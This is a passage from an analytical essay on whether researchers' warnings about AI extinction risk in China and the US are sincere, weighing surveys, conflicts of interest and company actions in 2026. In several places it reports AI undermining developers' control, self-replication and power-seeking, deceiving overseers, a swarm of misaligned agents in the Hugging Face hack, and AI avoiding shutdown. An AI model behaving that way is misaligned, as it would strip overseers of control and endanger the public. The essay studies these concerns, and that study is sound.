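Many of the scientists who have warned of extinction also take part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Each meeting ends with a joint statement. The table covers the first four meetings and lists only some of the signatories.

| Meeting | Some of the signatories | What they agreed |
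|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | AI may pose an existential risk within decades. Governments should require registration and audits of advanced systems, and developers should spend about 30% of their research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Yi Zeng, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its overseers |
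| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Zhang, Bengio, Russell | Losing control of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Countries should prepare for emergencies together and fund ways to verify one another's safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Hinton, Russell | Some systems already show a tendency to undermine their developers' control. Developers should prove safety before deployment, and countries should agree on red lines they can verify |

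The statements became more specific over time. At Ditchley Park the signatories named a general danger, while in Beijing they agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval", as Field and colleagues quote the text. Someone who thought recursive self-improvement was an absurd idea would have little reason to endorse that. The Beijing signatories included not only academics but also Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

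As evidence about the field, the dialogues have the weaknesses of any signed statement, and they also depend on who was invited. Western safety organisations helped to start the series and choose the guests. They had good reason to invite Chinese scientists who were likely to agree, so a researcher who thinks the whole subject is a distraction wouldn't have been invited.

### Safety research and company promises

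Researchers' choice of topics is another clue to their concerns. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and international cooperation, tracks this in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports. The 2025 edition found that the number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI had more than doubled in a year. The count included work on aligning models with human intentions and testing them for dangerous abilities.

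This growth suggests that more than a handful of celebrities care. But it doesn't measure belief, because scientists also choose topics that are well funded or fashionable, and someone may study how to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests without thinking AI could end humanity. Concordia itself wants more safety research, though its counts are based on published papers that others can check.

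In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. Among other things, they promised to set up safety teams and test their models for risks. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a promise of *anquan* can be mostly about hackers, leaked data or forbidden content. In July 2025 Concordia and Zhou Bowen's laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks that does include loss of control. The firms' commitments don't show what their engineers think about AI risk.

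### What the government has said

Chinese officials addressed the risk of losing control of AI well before the American warnings of 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this concern to a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Its drafters wrote that they couldn't rule out a future AI that obtains resources on its own, replicates itself and competes with humans for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the latest version includes a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

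China's leader, Xi Jinping, said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. Officials have also written rules, but these address more immediate problems. In May the regulator and other agencies told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final decision.

Scientists may well have helped put these ideas into the frameworks. The Chinese government also has its own reasons to dislike the idea of machines that nobody controls, since it already keeps close control of information and industry.

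### Who called the slowdown a "Cold War" tactic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter limits on selling chips to China. Within two days, headlines reported that China had dismissed the plan as a "Cold War" tactic or script. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to a 13 September editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper known for its nationalism. A headline writer paraphrased "playbook" as "tactic" in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

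Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used different words. He said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance and that everyone should develop AI together, as translated in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo does not mention the Cold War in either report. Collins (2026), in TechRadar's *Why experts question the validity of an AI slowdown*, combined the two statements and said "Beijing" had described the calls as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook.

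Reports differ on what the commerce ministry was criticizing. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the US wants technological hegemony. ABC News connects the ministry's criticism to a separate dispute over American claims that Chinese firms had copied US models by training on their output.

Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) mostly attacked what Amodei wrote about China. It quoted him saying that his measures could widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. A Chinese reader could object to that and still believe AI is dangerous. The editorial itself argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

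The paper also collected the views of three commentators. Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms policy, called Amodei's proposals groundless and hostile, and thought it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics-related AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, said that an AI company stops being an ordinary business once people describe its technology as decisive for civilisation. As Stan reports their remarks, none of the three commented on how likely a catastrophe is, and neither did the experts in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, who told the Global Times that both sides of the American debate want to contain China.

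The Chinese reaction therefore does not show whether the commentators are sceptical about AI risk or privately agree with Amodei about the danger. A state newspaper chose them, and nobody seems to have asked them what they think.

### The Qiushi essay

Two months later, on 16 November, a warning about human survival appeared in a much more authoritative publication, the Communist Party's main theory journal, Qiushi. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and major risks "threatening human survival" could even emerge.

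According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The idea wasn't quite new in official circles, since an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website had already explained the 2025 framework's principle as a guard against threats to human survival. But Qiushi's readers are Party officials, many of whom presumably never look at the regulator's site. Qiushi also repeated the passage on 27 November in its online digest *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so an editor evidently didn't consider it a mistake.

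The warning takes up one sentence near the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest is about the gap between rich and poor countries and about unnamed states that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs outside the UN. Qing blames these states for the lack of trust that hinders joint risk assessment. The survival risk thus supports the diplomatic argument that AI is too dangerous for any country to manage alone, so nobody should leave China out. The warning may still be sincere, but this argument gives the Party a reason to print it whether or not Chinese scientists are worried.

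The essay also can't be attributed to the researchers. The byline gives no post or institution, and the text mentions no survey of scientists or particular study. Yang's article about AI as a mere tool had appeared five months earlier in Qiushi's sister magazine, so Party journals have published both opinions.

### Is the concern hidden, or borrowed from a few famous names?

The record may be thin because many Chinese researchers are worried but express it through official channels. Chinese scientists who want to influence policy are more likely to advise a ministry, join an expert committee or give an interview to a Party newspaper than to resign publicly or sign a petition, as an American scientist might. Xue's committee post and Zeng's appearance in the People's Daily fit this explanation. So does the 2021 paper by Gao and Huang, since Gao had lectured the Party's Politburo on AI in 2018.

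Open criticism can also be risky. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars and that state media have likened worries about taxi drivers' jobs to Luddism. A lack of petitions from the staff of Chinese AI companies is therefore weak evidence that they are unworried. But many of the scholars and entrepreneurs in the article are openly optimistic and point to how quickly technology has made China richer. Their optimism suggests that caution doesn't explain all of the silence, though people can expect benefits from AI and still fear it, as Zeng and Sun's respondents showed.

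No observation could count against this explanation if official warnings are treated as scientists' concern and silence is treated as suppressed concern. Testing it would require evidence from the channels themselves, such as the minutes of expert committees or early drafts of the frameworks, which aren't public.

The rival explanation is that outsiders mistake a few internationally connected scientists for the whole field. Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Xue account for a large share of the Chinese statements that foreigners quote. Yao, Zhang and Xue also co-wrote the 2024 article in Science with Bengio and Hinton, and all four signed in Beijing. The best-known Chinese surveys come from Zeng's group. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) argues that the two countries share an interest in avoiding extinction, and it includes a picture of Chinese and American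 computer scientists whom the US senator Bernie Sanders had convened to warn about AI. Events like that give foreign audiences a clear impression of what "Chinese scientists" think, but the impression is based on two or three people. One reader of Corvino and Li's survey said that social media posts and articles about safety institutes had led them to believe that Chinese academics were more worried than American ones.

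This criticism of how people use the names is right, but it would be wrong to conclude that other researchers in China aren't worried. The 300 or so AI workers in Zeng and Sun's survey answered two years before the first dialogue, the growth in safety papers involves many more people than attend the meetings, and Zhou Zhihua argued against strong AI in 2018 without being prompted by a foreign petition. Both explanations can be true, since a few famous scientists may be unusual in how much they say to foreigners but fairly typical in what they believe.

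The evidence indicates that some senior scientists in China are seriously concerned about losing control of AI. Their concern predates the warnings of 2026 and is respectable enough to appear in Party publications. It is unknown how many ordinary researchers share it, or whether they put the risk at 1% or 20%.

### What a good survey in China would need

The sampling frame should start with authors who work in China, wherever they studied, and who have published in Chinese-language journals or at the big international conferences. It should also include technical staff at companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, many of whom no longer publish. A random sample from that list would be better than any sample now available.

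The questions should match ESPAI's so that the answers are comparable. Bilingual researchers should translate them into Chinese and then independently back into English, taking particular care with "AI safety" because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The survey should also ask respondents whether they have studied or worked abroad, to test directly whether concern is confined to researchers with international connections. With about 400 people in each group, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between the groups.

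Candour is the hardest problem. Foreign organisations have to run surveys in China through licensed local agencies, and respondents may wonder who will see their answers. A *list experiment* can help. The surveyor randomly divides people into two groups and asks each person only how many statements on a list they agree with. One group gets four harmless statements, and the other gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should slow down its AI development even if the US does not". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the difference gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement:

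$$2.5 - 2.1 = 0.4 = 40\%$$

Nobody, including the surveyor, learns what any individual thinks, but the estimate is less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and typical variation in the answers, the margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points, compared with about two for asking all 2,000 directly.

The surveyor should also ask some people the sensitive question directly and compare the results, because it isn't obvious whether pressure makes researchers understate or overstate their concern. A cautious researcher might have played down the risk of extinction before November 2026, but might simply repeat the warning now that Qiushi has printed it.

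## Whether concern follows the interests of those who state it

Researchers outside China, like those in it, have reasons to watch what they say about AI risk. An engineer at Anthropic may own shares worth millions of dollars, a safety researcher may depend on a single donor, and a sceptic may be raising money for his own company. Each has a *conflict of interest*, a personal or institutional gain that could bias their stated judgement. Because these interests favour different views, it is possible to check whether people tend to express the views that benefit them.

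### Who gains and who loses from a warning

An AI company might gain from warning about its own technology if the publicity makes its products look powerful, or if frightened legislators pass rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. But it might also lose a great deal. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Whatever prompted that order, a company that persuades officials its products are dangerous makes such orders more likely.

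Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and the market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, the Associated Press reported. A law that reduced this value by 1% would cost shareholders about $17.5 billion.

Safety researchers work with far less money, and much of it comes from a few philanthropists. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to help set up Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. In 2022 it gave about $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement the following year. In 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. A researcher at such an organisation who concluded that the danger was small might struggle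 to get the next grant. Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2023 ESPAI, though AI Impacts replies that it needn't please any funder because money for such work is easy to find.

Some of these donors also have a stake in the companies. Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, both invested early in Anthropic. Strict safety rules could reduce the value of their shares, and a reputation for caution could raise it.

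Sceptics of AI risk also have financial interests. Yann LeCun spent about twelve years at Meta, and his new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to develop an alternative to large language models. He calls those models a dead end, which is one of his reasons for not fearing them, and his investors are betting that he is right. Andrew Ng sits on the board of Amazon and runs a venture fund that raised $190 million in 2025. But Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it's hard to say which view of AI risk would benefit him most financially.

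Both sides also spend money on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports such rules.

Academics compete for attention and grants, and they can get both by worrying about AI risk or by dismissing it. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy offered $20 million for university research on safe AI systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, meanwhile, built a large readership for their newsletter and book *AI Snake Oil*.

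Someone profits from every position, so pointing out a motive settles very little. It is more useful to predict what people would say and do if the motive explained their views, and then check whether those predictions hold.

### The argument that warnings are marketing

In March 2023 the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant argued in *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be* that frightening talk helps AI companies sell their products. The argument can be set out in five steps:

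1. A company that sells AI gains when customers and investors think its systems are extraordinarily powerful.
2. Only an extraordinarily powerful system could wipe out humanity.
3. So a company gains from warning of extinction, whether or not its leaders believe the warning.
4. Its leaders issue the warning because of that gain.
5. Therefore the warning is no evidence of danger.

Quartz made a version of this argument about an earlier essay by Dario Amodei, describing it as partly a positioning statement. Amodei compared future AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" twelve times in the essay.

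The first two steps are reasonable, but the third leaves out that customers want systems to be controllable as well as powerful. A bank has little use for an agent that might break into other companies' computers. The danger can also be expensive. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The fourth step is a claim about psychology and needs its own evidence.

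If the argument is right, companies should issue their strongest warnings when they have something to sell. Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, is a good test because companies use a prospectus to present themselves to future shareholders. In it, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

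Legal caution probably explains much of that length. Shareholders can sue a company that hid an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything. Most of the section deals with ordinary threats to the business, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company said little about risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" because it wanted to sound like a normal company. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic was more reassuring when selling shares than its chief executive is elsewhere, which is the opposite of what the marketing argument predicts.

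If warning about AI's dangers helps sell AI, companies with similar products should also do it. But ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes Mark Zuckerberg as more optimistic than his rivals and opposed to a coordinated slowdown. It is plausible that such warnings are good marketing only for a company known for caution, such as Anthropic. That would limit the argument to Anthropic's brand, though, and OpenAI's leaders have issued similar warnings.

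### The argument that warnings are a bid for regulation

*Regulatory capture* means that rules end up serving the industry they were supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal, because an industry cares far more about its own regulation than the public does. Ng applied the idea to AI in October 2023, when he told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were creating fear of extinction to get laws against open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, because they would rather not compete with it. LeCun accused Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture that month.

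Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Rules on AI would require testing, audits and lawyers, which cost a small developer almost as much as a large one.
2. Large companies can therefore afford the rules more easily.
3. Legislators are more likely to pass such rules if they fear a catastrophe.
4. So large companies gain by spreading fear, and this is why they do it.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with annual revenue of $40 million would spend half.

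But a law can exempt small developers, and the best-known proposals do. California's SB 1047, a safety bill from 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Rules like these would not overload start-ups with paperwork, though they could still hurt open-source AI if they made large companies such as Meta afraid to release their models.

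SB 1047 is also a good test of what the companies wanted, because it would have regulated their most powerful models. It came a year after Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement. OpenAI and Google opposed it, which is evidence against the idea that they were spreading fear to get strict rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

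SB 1047 doesn't refute a second version of the capture argument, in which companies that expect regulation anyway may propose a mild law of their own to head off a tough one. On this view, the sign of capture is that companies call for regulation in general but oppose specific bills. This version predicts that companies will support mild laws, whereas the first predicts support for strict ones. Anyone who counts support for either kind as proof of capture has made the argument impossible to disprove.

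### Whether answers depend on the employer

If interests determined views, people who work for companies should answer surveys differently from academics. In the 2023 ESPAI, people in industry were much less likely to respond, but those who did gave similar answers. Their answers were anonymous, so nobody could use them to promote an employer or impress a regulator. The concern found in the survey therefore can't be mainly corporate publicity.

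The comparison is less informative about frontier AI companies, because "industry" also includes people who work on self-driving cars or detect credit card fraud. The 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held in 2025 are better evidence about staff at frontier companies. Seven of the researchers interviewed worked at such a company and four used to. Of the rest, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

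Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Current staff of frontier companies and academics differed over whether it was coming soon. The staff mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvements, while the academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 people who gave a clear answer expected existing trends to continue until AI could do the work of human AI researchers. Most of those who weren't very worried were academics.

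Some interviewees thought the companies' interests explained the gap, since companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate how fast they are moving. The founder of a start-up said the big labs have to manage investors' expectations in order to raise "another $20 billion every year".

But academics described pressures in the other direction. A PhD student said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academic culture treats people who don't criticise as people who don't know enough. A researcher at a frontier company, where leaders encouraged such discussions, thought academics avoided them partly because they feared losing funding. Interests could therefore produce the same gap by making company staff too credulous, academics too dismissive, or both.

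The interviews count against the idea that company staff talk about danger only to impress outsiders. Field and colleagues promised the staff anonymity, and the staff described regular conversations among themselves about self-improving AI. A company may still benefit from hiring people who sincerely believe in the danger, since people who think they are building the most important technology in history may work longer hours.

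The four former employees might have helped separate what people believe from what serves their interests, but their views on the path to automated research were mixed, and four people are too few to show a pattern. The sample was also not random. Of the 182 people invited, 14% agreed to take part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal recommendations or contacts from a training programme for safety researchers. Field was the only person who coded the themes, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to classify the positions shown in its charts.

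### People who left

Someone who gives up a job or money and keeps issuing the same warning is harder to accuse of serving an employer's interests. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said that Google had acted very responsibly. When Ng said that fear of extinction was a ploy by big companies, Hinton replied that his own departure didn't fit that claim.

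Hinton's departure from Google fits poorly with Ng's theory, because he had no reason to scare legislators on the company's behalf after he left. But he gave up less than a younger researcher would have, since he was well past the usual retirement age and Google had bought his small company for $44 million a decade earlier. He has also gained from his warnings, which have made him far more famous, though he was already well known.

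Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger risk in 2024. When he left OpenAI, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and he risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned, if he didn't sign, The New York Times reported. He refused. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested shares, but he couldn't have known this when he refused.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees have to stay for six months before they own any shares, so he left with none. Anthropic went public about ten weeks later. In his resignation post, he wrote that people who build AI really do believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The post had more than 115 million views within days.

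Coxon said that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. That is true, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, where he used to work, so he could profit if talk of extinction makes the whole industry look valuable. Yet he also attacked OpenAI, writing that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its rivals, but that he worried about what competition would lead to. Somebody who only wanted attention would probably have made a more dramatic accusation.

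The reply from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, is in some ways stronger evidence, because he still works there. He agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to find one. That statement has no obvious benefit for a company that markets itself as careful, ten weeks before it offers shares to the public.

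These cases show that some insiders are sincere, but not how many, because people who leave quietly, or who stop worrying and stay, don't make the news. The same test has to apply to sceptics. LeCun left Meta and went on saying he wasn't worried, so loyalty to Meta can't have been the main reason for his opinion.

### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the hack of Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the essay the same day.

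Each of them may have gained from doing so. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This gives rivals a reason to accept the plan, but it also means that the leading companies would keep their lead. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the same day for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which would hurt some of the company's competitors.

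Musk's company sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, so he was agreeing with a major customer. He also has a record of acting against what he says. In March 2023 he signed the pause letter and registered xAI, which builds the kind of system the pause would have covered.

Berkowitz suggests another motive that all four shared, which is that the companies could hope to avoid harsher limits by proposing their own. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. The timing fits this motive, which is the second version of the capture argument, but it also fits a sincere reaction to the summer's events, because the same events, the hack and Coxon's resignation, had alarmed Congress.

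Altman did accept some costs. According to ABC News, he said that safety measures such as monitoring have "significant costs" and that pacing was worth them. He also said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. People who hold OpenAI shares didn't have to give up the money, but they had to wait longer to sell, at a time when nobody knew how long the boom would last.

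Some of those who dismissed the calls also had an interest in the outcome. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Donald Trump, whose administration had staked a good deal on American leadership in AI, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. David Sacks, a technology investor who had worked for Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know that "this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

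Under Sacks's test, a company that slowed down alone would give strong evidence that it meant what it said, because it would lose business. But failing the test wouldn't show that a company was insincere, since it might believe that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. Coxon described colleagues who reason this way, and thought they sometimes took their fear of OpenAI or China too far.

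### What the companies did next

Anthropic didn't pass Sacks's test. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also finds that its main business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". That doesn't strictly contradict the prospectus, but an investor who read it would not have guessed that forgoing self-improvement was a serious option. According to Mills, Anthropic also acknowledged in the prospectus that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

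Anthropic and OpenAI have partly kept their promises about evaluators. Amodei promised outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, with badges and laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised.

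One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire, another of the four, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it evaluates has a conflict of interest too.

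OpenAI and Anthropic have also published charts of how their models' *pretraining loss* has changed over time, which they would normally keep secret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so a lower loss means a better model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's chart in November and suggested that companies could agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they were able to monitor their systems well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, presents Anthropic's chart and discusses the measure's drawbacks. Publishing the charts doesn't slow development by itself, but it gives competitors a little useful information, which a company with no interest in pacing would have little reason to do.

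Anthropic's draft legislation looks weaker than what the company had called for publicly. In September, Heck called for a national law with the power to block unsafe models. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the law would override some state laws. The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and that Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

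The draft is evidence against the first version of the capture argument, in which companies want strict rules to crush small rivals. It fits the second version well, but it would also fit a sincere company that thought a modest law had a better chance of passing. In his November essay, Amodei asks for more, including speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement" and a legal requirement for embedded evaluators. Limits on "full" self-improvement would still leave room for a good deal of partial self-improvement, on which Anthropic's business plan depends.

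Anthropic most clearly accepted a loss over a different danger, when it refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Nolan reports that a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. The company told investors that the dispute could do lasting harm to its reputation and drive away customers. Anthropic was willing to lose business over a principle, but so far it has not been willing to fall behind its competitors in building more capable AI.

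### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

A drug company has a strong motive to say that its new drug works, and many new drugs do work. Regulators ask for a trial instead of assuming from the motive that the drug is useless. Similarly, nobody can find out whether AI is dangerous by studying the finances of those who say it is. The last step of the marketing argument therefore fails, even if every other step is correct.

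A motive does affect how much weight to give to somebody's word. What matters is whether the person would have issued the warning anyway:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{warning if the danger is serious})}{P(\text{warning if it is not})}$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the danger is serious, and then hears one warning. The probabilities in this table are invented.

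| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance if it isn't | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist with nothing to gain | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Executive who gains somewhat | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Executive who would always warn | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The more someone gains from a warning, the less it should change the reader's mind. A warning from the executive who would always give one is not evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety either, so the estimate stays at 10%. The same calculation applies to reassurance, so a reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should also discount Zuckerberg's optimism.

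A speaker's motives matter most when others can't check the claim. When Anthropic reports how much of its research is now done by AI, outsiders mostly have to take its word. When Hinton argues that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, his finances don't matter, because readers can examine the argument. Testimony deserves extra weight when it goes against the speaker's interests, as Hubinger's did.

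### How selection can look like bias

Almost everyone who works on AI safety is worried about AI. Critics sometimes suspect that people in the field are worried because their salaries depend on it, but the same pattern would appear if salaries had no effect and people joined the field because they were already worried.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers are very worried about AI risk. Thirty of them move into safety work because they think it's urgent, and nine of the other 900 move because they find it interesting. The safety field now has 39 people, 77% of whom are very worried, compared with 7% of the researchers who stayed where they were. Nobody has changed their opinion, for money or any other reason. A survey taken now would find a strong link between worry and employer, but it wouldn't show which came first.

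Selection also affects who works at AI companies. Some company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed said that "deep believers" in the technology tend to leave universities for the frontier labs. This would make company staff more confident about rapid progress than academics are, even if the companies never pressured them. Sceptics presumably stay away, since someone who considers large language models a dead end has little reason to work at OpenAI.

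Even if everyone is sincere, selection can distort what gets published. A donor who supports only worried researchers will increase the number of papers that argue for danger, because people who reach the opposite conclusion have to find other work. Open Philanthropy seems to have been aware of this, since in 2023 it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI risk.

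Separating selection from bias would require asking the same researchers about AI risk before they took a job, a few years into it, and after they left. If worried people take safety jobs and their estimates of the risk then stay the same, selection explains the pattern. If their estimates rise after they start and fall after they leave, the job is probably affecting their judgement. A rise that persists after they leave would be harder to interpret, because people in those jobs also learn things that outsiders don't.

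## Whether concern follows the evidence

People can form a belief out of self-interest or under the influence of their peers and still revise it when the facts change. If researchers' concern about AI follows the evidence, those who know the relevant research should answer differently from those who don't, good arguments should change some researchers' minds, and they should revise their estimates when AI does something unexpected. Their concern could fall as well as rise, because evidence can be reassuring.

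### Familiarity with safety ideas

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to a test of knowledge. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) answered. They rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the general form of Geoffrey Hinton's worry that AI will seek survival and control as subgoals. 21% said they knew the idea well or fairly well, and many others had at least come across the term, so the abstract's statement that only 21% had heard of it is wrong.

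The respondents who knew least about safety ideas were also the least concerned. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

The relationship is weaker than this comparison suggests. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for roughly 5% of the variation in the answers.

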